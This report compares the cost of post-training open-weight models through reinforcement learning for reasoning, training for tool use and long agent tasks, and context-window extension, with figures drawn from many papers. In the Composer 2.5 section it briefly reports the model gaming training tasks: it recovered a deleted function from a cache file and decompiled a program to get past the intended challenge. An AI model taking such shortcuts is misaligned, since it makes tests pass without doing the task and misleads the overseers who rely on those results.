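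Ye and colleagues also tested how much the LIMO result depended on pretraining by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but Alibaba had pretrained it on poorer data, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. Model size matters too, since the smaller Qwen2.5 models mentioned earlier improved little or got worse when trained on 29 solutions that helped the 32-billion-parameter version.

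### Rewarding correct answers

The reward in RL can be simple. In *DAPO* (2025), an open-source RL system, an attempt gets +1 if its final answer matches the correct one and −1 if it doesn't.

Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a method that has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is correct. The correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get −1, so the average is −0.5. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempt more likely because its reward is 1.5 above the average, and makes those in the other attempts less likely because their rewards are 0.5 below it. GRPO also rescales these differences. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

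In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) cheaply improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by training adapters with RL. They used two Nvidia L40S processors, which rent for about a dollar an hour each. Their best model's AIME 2024 score rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and its average over six tests rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. It was trained on only 7,000 problems, and a version trained on 93,700 did no better.

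The paper gives the cost as 9 dollars, 8 for training and 1 for testing. This includes training only up to the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through the run. Finding that checkpoint required testing several, which raised the cost to 31 dollars, and all the paper's experiments together cost 526 dollars. The researchers also chose the checkpoint by its scores on the same tests they reported, which favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. The rise from 23.3% to 43.3% on 30 problems is an increase from 7 correct answers to 13.

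In addition, DeepSeek had already trained the starting model to imitate R1, so the 9 dollars paid for improving an existing reasoning model. The earlier training would have cost about 1,000 dollars if it used the same 800,000 solutions as the 32-billion-parameter version.

### Thirteen parameters

How small can the change to the weights be? Ordinary LoRA can't shrink very far. Even at rank 1, an adapter for Llama 3 8B has about 3 million parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) introduced a smaller version called TinyLoRA. It breaks each weight matrix W into its strongest directions and trains a few numbers that control how to recombine them:

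W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and each P is a random matrix. Training leaves all of these fixed and changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many layers can share.

Training 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Imitation reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

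Morris and colleagues think the difference comes from what the model has to absorb under each method. Imitation trains the model on every token of a worked solution, including the writer's phrasing and layout, without indicating which tokens matter for getting the answer right. If a 200-token solution carries one bit per token, the model has 200 bits to fit. In RL, the model writes the text itself, and the only new information is whether each attempt succeeded, which is at most 4 bits for four attempts. Over many attempts, features unrelated to success appear about equally often in good and bad solutions, so their effects cancel out. This is a hypothesis, and the researchers note that imitation might behave differently if the model wrote the solutions itself.

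Imitation can still work with a fairly small adapter. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solutions from R1. The adapter achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, depending on the test. It had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, which can still mean millions for a model of that size.

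Finding the 13 numbers still took some computing. The GSM8K run went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts each time, for a total of 90,000 attempts. If each attempt averaged 300 tokens, the run would cost about 4 dollars. The researchers also tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, which would bring the cost to about 90 dollars.

The gain on GSM8K may be smaller than it looks. A table elsewhere in the paper, which takes its baseline from earlier work, lists the untrained model at 88.2% rather than 76%, which would make the gain less than 4 points. The harder tests give better evidence. The average score over GSM8K and five harder sets of problems rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters achieved about two-thirds of the full gain. All the tests were in mathematics. Llama models needed roughly ten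 times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

### The limits of the starting model

If 26 bytes can improve a model's reasoning this much, the model must already have been able to do most of the work. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?* They compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

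pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2%. RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The averages over both problems are as follows.

| Attempts (k) | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

After RL, a model is far better on the first attempt but solves fewer problems when given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model without RL was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, RL raised the share of training problems solved in a single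 attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. They concluded that RL mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely.

A model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the starting model solved. Leaving aside one unclear case, five of six problems had at least one valid solution. Programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because the code must pass a set of tests.

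By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its starting model at every k tested. It seems to have learned methods from those solutions that it would rarely or never have produced without them.

Supporters of RL reply that these training runs were too short. ProRL, a 2025 project that ran RL for much longer, claimed to have taken a model beyond the limits of its starting point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for a curriculum, which presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Yue and colleagues left the question open. They trained on 2,000 problems with 8 attempts at each. Increasing the attempts to 32 improved pass@k slightly, but the starting model still scored higher at large k.

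Longer runs also bring new problems. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending a run with the same settings caused a sudden drop in scores on programming tasks. In other cases, progress stalled while the model drifted sharply from the reference copy meant to keep it stable. To continue training, the researchers had to replace the reference copy with a newer version of the model and restart the optimiser.

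For most downstream actors, the first-attempt score matters more than the dispute, because a correct solution that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. The dispute is more important to anyone trying to get a model to solve problems it has never solved.

### Random rewards

An experiment by Shao and colleagues in 2025 raised further doubts about what RL teaches. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

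On average, random rewards should push a model in no particular direction. One explanation for the gains is clipping, which limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability, often to within 20% of its old value. A token at 90% can't fall below 72%, but its upper limit is 108%, so the limit doesn't stop it from rising to 100%. A token at 10% has to stay between 8% and 12%. Clipping therefore favours tokens that are already likely. In Qwen, that could strengthen a tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics.

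Another explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test, MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards make the model switch from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the test's prompt format didn't suit the model before this training, so its starting score was probably too low. Some of the apparent gain in reasoning may come from adapting to the format.

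Neither explanation is conclusive. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found none of its training datasets among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect of clipping mainly to a change in how varied the model's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens, with rewards decided by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction seems to have brought out useful behaviour that some of the random updates then strengthened.

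These doubts also apply to the results that took little training, since s1, LIMO and the 13-parameter model all started from Qwen2.5. Muennighoff and colleagues removed test questions from the data they used to train s1, but they couldn't remove them from the data Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5. Tests newer than the starting model are safer. Tina's best model improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on AIME 2025, which took place after DeepSeek had released the starting model. That is three more problems solved, half the gain on the 2024 test.

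### When reasoning becomes expensive

RL is cheap when a model already solves a problem fairly often, because a model that succeeds with probability p needs an average of 1/p attempts for its first success. If an 8-billion-parameter model writes 5,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt takes about 8 × 10¹³ operations and costs about 0.027 cents.

| Chance of success per attempt | Cost of the first success | For 10,000 such problems |
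|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7 cents | about $270 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.70 | about $27,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $270 | about $2.7 million |

A 5,000-token solution from a stronger model would cost 2.5 cents at 5 dollars per million tokens. On these assumptions, imitation is a cheaper source of correct solutions than RL when the model being trained succeeds less than about once in 100 attempts. The table overstates the cost of RL if practice on easier problems also improves success on harder ones, which long runs and curricula rely on.

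The developer of the strongest model has no better model to imitate, so it has to pay for the search. OpenAI described the training of its first reasoning model, o1, as large-scale RL but didn't publish the method. DeepSeek trained R1 with RL on millions of samples over several stages, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. If that meant 5 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the formula gives a cost of about 50,000 dollars for a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. The real cost was probably several times higher, because RL uses processors inefficiently and the estimate leaves out failed runs. Even so, the estimate is more than 5,000 times the cost of Tina's best checkpoint. More recent RL also uses longer tasks, such as the coding tasks for Inkling 2 Small, which can each take far more tokens than a mathematics problem.

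Costs rise most when the model lacks the underlying knowledge, as Qwen1.5 did. Ye and colleagues report that Meta pretrained Llama 3 on 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text would cost about $2.4 million, compared with $28 for the fine-tuning run in *s1*.

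## What does it cost to teach tool use and long tasks?

Training a small model to write correctly formatted requests to a search engine or another program costs about a dollar in computing. Researchers spent between 75 and 3,000 dollars training a larger model to repair software with such tools. Having a better model to copy kept the cost this low. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, wanted a model that stays dependable over hundreds of steps. It says it used about three times as much computing as had gone into the model it started from.

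An agent is a model that works towards a goal by using tools repeatedly. It has to format its requests so that software can read them, choose the right tools in a sensible order, and finish a long task even when some steps go wrong. Formatting is the cheapest of these abilities to teach, and finishing long tasks is by far the most expensive.

### One training example

Suppose a user asks whether Oslo or Bergen is colder. The training example begins with a list of the available tools and the user's question. Then comes text that the model should learn to write, which is a line or two of reasoning and a request:

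`{"tool": "get_temperature", "city": "Oslo"}`

Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the weather program and adds its output, −4, to the text. The example continues with a request for Bergen's temperature, the output 3, and the answer that Oslo is 7 degrees colder.

The model needs the tool's output to answer the question, but it shouldn't learn to write that output itself. A model trained to predict the temperature might make one up instead of waiting for the real one. The training software therefore gives each token a weight m of 1 or 0 and minimises

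−(sum over all tokens of m × log p(token | everything before it))

The loss weight is 1 for the model's reasoning, tool requests and final answer, and 0 for the tool list, the question and the tool's output. The tool's output still affects what the model writes next, so the model learns to use it.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on ten thousand examples of 500 tokens each would cost about 80 cents of computing. Someone who runs the model themselves can also enforce the format of a tool request without training, by blocking any token that would break it. The request will then always be readable, though it may still contain wrong details, such as the wrong city.

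Much of the early work taught models to write valid tool requests. *Toolformer* (2023) had a model insert requests into ordinary text, then trained it on the ones whose results made the following words easier to predict. *Gorilla* (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to write calls to machine-learning libraries. Many recent open-weight models can already write valid requests on release. *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) notes that 90.6% of tool calls by GLM-4.5, a model from Z.ai, succeed.

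### Errors over many steps

A 90.6% success rate would be far too low if every failed call ruined the task. In *SERA* (2026), Shen, Tormoen and colleagues estimate that a coding agent takes about 35 turns per task. With one tool call per turn, it would get through all of them without a failure only 3% of the time. In practice, the agent usually sees an error message and tries again. If each step fails with probability e, and the agent recovers from a share r of its failures, its chance of finishing n steps is

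success = (1 − e × (1 − r))ⁿ

If the agent fails at 9.4% of steps and recovers from nine in ten of those failures, it finishes a 35-step task 72% of the time, but a 350-step task only 4% of the time. To finish the longer task 72% of the time, it would have to cut its rate of unrecovered errors to a tenth of its current level. Real errors are not independent or equally serious, so this is only a rough model.

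### Seventy-eight demonstrations

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters, on just 78 demonstrations of long tasks. Sixty of the tasks came from working developers and researchers, and GPT-5 wrote the other 18 based on real code changes on GitHub. Four PhD students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, which had access to tools through a command-line program, and repeated each task until it succeeded. The demonstrations averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000.

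The model's score on AgencyBench, a test of software development and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that choosing demonstrations well matters more for training agents than having a lot of data.

The evidence for such a general conclusion is thin. AgencyBench has only ten tasks, one of which is to build a chat program in C++ in five increasingly difficult stages. The same research group wrote the tasks, and they resemble the training tasks, which came from the same two fields. The model's unweighted average across seven scores from other tests of coding and tool use rose from 42.1% to 45.6% with the command-line program, and from 48.7% to about 50% without it.

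The paper gives no cost. The 78 demonstrations contain about 3.3 million tokens, and GLM-4.5 uses roughly 32 billion parameters per token, so one training pass over them would cost about 2 dollars. But updating every weight would require more than 70 H100s just for their memory. The students' time probably cost much more than the computing, about 23,000 dollars if each demonstration took a day and a day cost 300 dollars, which are both guesses.

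Much of the ability was already in GLM-4.5, because Z.ai had trained it for agent work. Training on the same demonstrations raised the score of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller version with 106 billion parameters, from 17.0% to 34.3%, which is still below GLM-4.5's score before it was trained on them.

### Coding agents from synthetic tasks

Shen and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), replaced the human demonstrators with software. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher in most experiments.

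To create a task, their software picks a random function from one of 121 codebases and tells the teacher, vaguely, that it has a certain kind of bug. The teacher looks around, changes something and then writes a description of the change, in the style of a request to a software project. In a fresh attempt, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change again. The software compares the two results line by line:

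recall = changed lines that appear in both attempts ÷ changed lines in the first attempt

This method works on any codebase, including a company's private one. Earlier methods checked each solution by running the project's tests, so they worked only on codebases with good tests.

The check made little difference. With up to 7,400 training examples, the model learned about as well from unchecked attempts as from attempts that reproduced every line. This resembles the result in *s1*, where only about half of the worked solutions were correct. Shen and colleagues suggest that models at this level mainly need to learn to navigate a codebase and turn an intention into an edit, and that correctness may matter more once they can.

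The researchers measured progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. A model solves a problem if its change makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. The costs below cover generating the examples and training on them. They assume a price of 2 dollars per H100-hour, half the price used elsewhere in this comparison of methods.

| Training examples | Cost | Problems solved |
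|---|---|---|
| none | none | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 4,200 | $784 | 41.8% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first 400 examples cost about 8 dollars for each percentage point gained. Going from 7,400 to 16,000 examples cost about 600 dollars per point. A curve fitted to these results puts the cost of reaching 50% at about 15,000 dollars, though that is well beyond the range the researchers tested.

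The paper's best model, trained on 25,224 examples from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, solved 49.5%. The paper's headline figure of 2,000 dollars is the cost of matching DeepSWE, an earlier model that solves 42.2%. At the rate in the table, the best model would have cost about 4,700 dollars. The actual cost was probably higher, because GLM-4.6 is over three times the size of GLM-4.5-Air.

RL on the same starting model was much more expensive. DeepSWE took 9,180 H100-hours, or about $18,400 at the same price. Another RL project, SkyRL-Agent, spent about $9,200 to reach 39.4%. Neither project copied a stronger agent, whereas Shen and colleagues' main teacher already solved 50.5% of the problems. Shen and colleagues' costs leave out what Z.ai spent on training that teacher. They also expect imitation to help little once a model catches up with its teacher.

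### What the starting model already knew

In the same experiments, Shen and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning from 4,200 examples and left only the tool calls. After training on these, Qwen3 solved 23.0% of the problems, slightly fewer than before any training. With the reasoning included, it solved 41.0%. Qwen3 could already write the calls, so training on them alone added nothing. The useful part of the examples was the reasoning about what to do next.

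A comparison of two teachers supports this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet performs about as well on SWE-bench as GLM-4.5-Air, but its recorded reasoning is shorter. With a similar number of examples, students trained on Claude's examples solved 30.0%, while those trained on GLM-4.5-Air's solved 38.5%. For the Claude comparison, the researchers used only attempts with a perfect recall score, so the two sets of examples may have differed in other ways too.

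Even a model that writes good tool calls can struggle in unfamiliar software. Shen and colleagues trained a model with one set of tools and then connected it to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, which has differently named tools. They had to write a translator that matched the training format exactly, including the spaces. When the formats differed, the model could get stuck checking an edit it had already made. It also tried to call a "submit" tool that Claude Code doesn't have.

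### Composer 2

Cursor avoided this mismatch by training Composer 2, released in March 2026, inside a copy of its own product. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes two main stages of training. They started from Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token.

The first stage was continued pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. Cursor did most of it on passages of 32,000 tokens, then did a shorter run on passages of up to 256,000 tokens and a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. The model's loss on Cursor's own codebase fell steadily, but each equal reduction took several times as much compute as the one before.

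To test whether a lower loss led to a better agent, the team ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They gave three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same fine-tuning and RL. Copies with a lower loss earned higher rewards in RL. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says better base knowledge "reliably" produces a better agent, which is a strong claim to base on three copies of a much smaller model.

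There is still good reason to expect the effect, because RL can only reinforce successes that occur. Suppose fixing a bug requires one particular edit of 200 tokens. If continued pretraining lowers the average loss on those tokens by 0.01, the probability of writing the whole edit rises by a factor of e^(200 × 0.01), or about 7.4. More attempts succeed, so RL has more successes to reinforce. Most bugs have several possible fixes, so the real effect is harder to calculate.

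In the RL stage, the model worked on realistic coding tasks with the tools it would have in the product. Cursor ran a second copy of its servers for this purpose. Each attempt had its own virtual computer, and each cluster could run hundreds of thousands of these. The reward depended mainly on the solution's quality, with penalties for taking too long and for habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished.

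When a long task exceeds its context window, Composer 2 summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learns to keep the details it will need later. RL improved both the model's average result and its best result over several attempts, in contrast to Yue and colleagues' findings.

Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a test built from Cursor engineers' own work. Its tasks have much shorter instructions than those in two versions of SWE-bench and require a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual was smaller, from 65.1% to 73.7%. Much of that gain may come from fitting the model to Cursor's tools, since Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 in its own software. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the score rose from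 47.3% to 61.7%, while Moonshot reports 50.8% for Kimi K2.5.

### Three quarters of the computing

Cursor didn't mention Kimi in its launch announcement. After users noticed references to Kimi, Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot confirmed that Kimi was the foundation and described Cursor's RL as "high-compute" without giving a figure.

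If Robinson's estimate is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. That would be nine times the share of the original compute at which European rules treat a downstream actor as a provider. Neither company has published its total. If Kimi K2.5 had been trained on 30 trillion tokens, Cursor's part would have cost about $57 million at $4 per H100-hour. Cursor's newer processors and less precise arithmetic would lower that cost, while the inefficiency of RL would raise it.

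The next version, Composer 2.5, uses the same base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts additional training and RL at 85% of the model's total computing. That would be 5.7 times the base model's share, nearly twice the ratio for Composer 2. Cursor doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so the two may not be comparable. Scores rose from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench.

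Part of the extra work went into finding individual mistakes in very long attempts. An agent might call a tool that doesn't exist, see the error, then finish the task with hundreds of correct calls. The mistake hardly changes the final reward, so ordinary RL does little to discourage it. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the probability of each next token. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint.

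Composer 2 had also begun to solve most of its training tasks, so it had little left to learn from them. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and made harder ones as training went on. In one kind, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model must rebuild it so that the original tests pass. The model sometimes took shortcuts. In one case it recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing code. Cursor had to monitor for such shortcuts, which added to the cost of supplying the tasks.

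Outside tests suggest that Cursor's investment produced a competitive coding model. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents, with 63 points against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5 at their higher settings. Composer cost 44 cents per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude. Cursor still decided to train its next model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing.

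### Interference between reasoning and tool use

Some of the cost of training agents may come from training the same weights for both reasoning and tool use. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, studied this in small models that answer factual questions with a search engine. For each attempt, they calculated how training on the search requests and training on the reasoning would each change the weights. The two changes were in directions nearly at right angles to each other.

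They then froze the original weights and trained two adapters, one used while the model writes a search request and one used for everything else. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average score on seven sets of questions rose from 33.6% under ordinary joint training to 39.9%. A single adapter with the same total rank did no better than joint training, so the gain didn't come from more trainable parameters.

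The right angles don't fully explain this result. A step midway between two perpendicular directions still moves the model along both, about 71% as far as a step of the same length along either one. That would slow training, but wouldn't necessarily leave the model worse at either skill. When the researchers gave both models the same search results, the model with separate adapters still answered more accurately. This is better evidence of harm, since joint training seems to have weakened the reasoning itself.

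Joint training hurt performance most on questions that models trained on only one of the skills could already answer, and it often helped on questions that needed both. Li and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, on tasks much shorter than Cursor's. Cursor updated all of Composer 2's weights together during RL and still got large gains, but it didn't report a comparison with separate training. Training two adapters takes little more compute than training one, though switching between them in the middle of an answer makes it harder to serve many users at once.

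## How far can the context window be stretched cheaply?

A downstream actor can spend a few hundred dollars on computing to make a 7-billion-parameter model accept inputs 16 times longer than any in its original training. Getting the model to use everything in a long input is harder. In tests published in May 2026, leading commercial models still lost accuracy as inputs grew from 128,000 to a million tokens. Long inputs also take extra memory every time someone runs the model, regardless of how well it was trained.

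A model's context window depends mainly on the length of the passages it was trained on. The software will often run on longer passages, but the output becomes incoherent. Researchers measure this with perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. Meta trained its first LLaMA models, released in 2023, on passages of 2,048 tokens, and their perplexity was about 7 on book excerpts of that length. On longer excerpts it rose above 1,000, about as high as an untrained model's.

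### Rotary position embeddings

The failure comes from the way models represent word order. In attention, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a query and a key. It multiplies a token's query by each earlier token's key to get a score, and a higher score gives that earlier token more influence. Queries and keys computed from the words alone would contain little information about the order of the words.

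Most open-weight models add this information with rotary position embeddings, or RoPE. The software splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as the hand of a clock, and turns it by an angle that depends on the token's position m:

angle of hand j = m × ωⱼ, where ωⱼ = b^(−2j/d)

Here d is the length of the query, b is a constant called the base, often 10,000, and j runs from 0 to d/2 − 1. With d = 128 there are 64 hands. The fastest turns about 57 degrees per token and completes a turn every six tokens or so, while the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens. The score between a query at position m and a key at position n is then

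score = sum over j of aⱼ × cos((m − n) × ωⱼ + φⱼ)

where aⱼ and φⱼ depend on the content of the two tokens. Only the distance m − n matters, so a pattern such as "look at the previous word" works anywhere in the text.

In rotary position embeddings with a base of 10,000 and a head dimension of 128, the slowest-rotating pair of dimensions turns only 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. A model trained at that length has never processed a larger angle for that pair, but at position 32,768 the angle reaches 217 degrees. The fastest pair doesn't have this problem because it completes about 650 turns within 4,096 tokens, so the model has already seen its full range of angles.

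Training produces sensible scores only at the distances it covers. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, fitted a curve of this form to random points at distances up to 2,048. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 in that range and exceeded 8,000 beyond it. Attention raises e to the power of each score, so a token with a huge score gets nearly all the influence. This explains why a model can fail to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the answer is at position 2,900. The answer is within the trained distance, but tokens near the start of the text are not, and their huge scores leave the answer with almost no influence.

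### Position interpolation

Simply fine-tuning a model on longer passages extends its context window very slowly. After more than 10,000 training steps, Chen and colleagues had increased the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

Their alternative was to squeeze the new positions into the old range. If L is the original length and L′ the new one, the software replaces each position m with

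m × L / L′

Every position below L′ then becomes a position below L. For a model trained on 4,096 tokens and extended to 32,768, the ratio is 1/8, so position 16,384 becomes 2,048 and the next position becomes 2,048.125. Fractional positions work because a hand can turn by any angle. Multiplying positions by 1/8 is the same as slowing every hand to an eighth of its speed, so the slowest hand again stays within 27 degrees.

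The model still needs some training to adapt to the smaller angles. Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B for 1,000 steps to extend its context window to 32,768 tokens. Its perplexity at that length was 6.77, compared with 7.20 for the original model at 2,048, so the extra text improved its predictions. Its perplexity on short passages was almost unchanged, at 7.23. The choice of training text made little difference, so the researchers suggested that the model was adapting to the new positions, not acquiring new knowledge.

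### Fast and slow hands

Slowing every hand equally makes nearby tokens harder to tell apart. In the eightfold extension, the fastest hand moves 7 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57, so the model has to identify the previous token from a much smaller difference in angle. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) say in *YaRN* that models extended this way began to degrade beyond about eight times the original length, even after fine-tuning, although Chen and colleagues had reported good results at sixteen times.

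YaRN slows only the hands that need it. For each hand, let r be the number of turns it completes within the original window, and let s = L′/L. For Llama models, the rule is:

- If r is below 1, divide the hand's speed by s, because the model has not seen a full turn.
- If r is above 32, leave the speed alone, because the model has seen every angle many times.
- In between, mix the two speeds, using γ = (r − 1)/31 as the share of the original speed.

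A hand that makes 16.5 turns has γ = 0.5, so an eightfold extension slows it to 0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5 × 1, or about 56%, of its original speed. YaRN also multiplies all the scores by a constant, about 1.46 in this case, which concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens. According to the survey *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), later models including Llama 3.1 adopted YaRN.

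A simpler approach is to raise the base b, which slows the slowest rotations most and doesn't affect the fastest at all. The right value is hard to predict, so users usually have to find it by trial and error.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LongRoPE2* that all these rules underestimate how much the slow hands need slowing. Few texts contain a word whose meaning depends on another word 2,000 tokens earlier, so these hands get little useful training even within the original window. Their usable range is therefore smaller than calculated, and they need slowing by somewhat more than s.

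LongRoPE2 finds the speeds by search. The researchers inserted a short "needle" of text at the start of a book and asked the model to repeat it at the end. They tried many sets of speeds, kept those that gave the lowest perplexity on the needle's tokens, varied them slightly and tested the new sets. Then they trained the model on long passages with the new speeds and on short passages with the original ones. The finished model runs with the original speeds until the text outgrows the original window.

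### Training budgets

The costs in the table use the same formula and prices as before. For the first two methods, the token count is the number of steps times the batch size times the passage length.

| Model and method | New window | Training tokens | Cost by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, position interpolation (2023) | 32,768 | 4.2 billion | about $600 |
| Llama 2 7B, YaRN (2023) | 65,536 | 1.7 billion | about $240 |
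| Llama 3 8B, LongRoPE2 (2025) | 131,072 | 10 billion | about $1,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own extension (2024) | 131,072 | 800 billion | about $128,000 |

YaRN's training took 400 steps and used less than about 0.1% as much text as the original pretraining. ProLong, a 2024 project that started from Llama 3 8B, used about 40 billion tokens, which would cost about $6,400 by the formula. Meta's own extension used 800 billion tokens, in six stages of gradually increasing length, according to Shang and colleagues.

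Meta's larger budget may have improved scores on short tests as well as lengthening the context window. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 57.2 on five short tests, slightly above the original Llama 3 8B's 56.5, while the LongRoPE2 version fell to 55.7. Part of that fall was in grade-school mathematics, where LongRoPE2 lowered the score from 54.1% to 50.8% and YaRN lowered it to 42.5%.

The formula is less accurate here than for ordinary fine-tuning, because it leaves out attention. At 131,072 tokens, each token in Llama 3 8B attends to an average of 65,536 earlier tokens. By a rough count, this takes twice as much computing as multiplying by the weights, so training at this length takes about three times as much computing as the formula gives. Shang and colleagues' run took 54 hours on 64 A100s, an older Nvidia processor, which would cost about 6,900 dollars at an assumed 2 dollars per processor-hour.

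Extending larger models costs even more. *MrRoPE* (2026) cites 57,740 processor-hours for extending the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens, or about 115,000 dollars at the same price. Even a cheap run needs many processors at once. Chen and colleagues used 128 A100s for their longest extensions, mainly because they needed the memory.

Long training passages can also be scarce. *SpectralShift* (2026) used 10 billion tokens to extend a model's context window to 32,000 tokens, but only about a quarter of the training tokens came from passages of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Most of its experiments were at 64,000 tokens because its dataset had too few passages longer than 128,000.

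### Recent alternatives

*AdaRoPE* (2026) freezes the model and adjusts only the rotation speeds and a few scaling factors, using as few as 100 samples. Models extended this way from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens did much better on long tasks than models extended with YaRN. If each sample filled the new window, one pass over 100 samples would cost about 2 dollars for an 8-billion-parameter model. The best results also required training an adapter.

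A finished model may not need rotation at all. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, removed it from pretrained models and then trained them briefly at their original length. This can work because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token has one token to attend to and the thousandth has a thousand, so the model can compute positions from that difference. Models trained without position embeddings from the start learn more slowly, so the method, DroPE, keeps the embeddings for most of pretraining.

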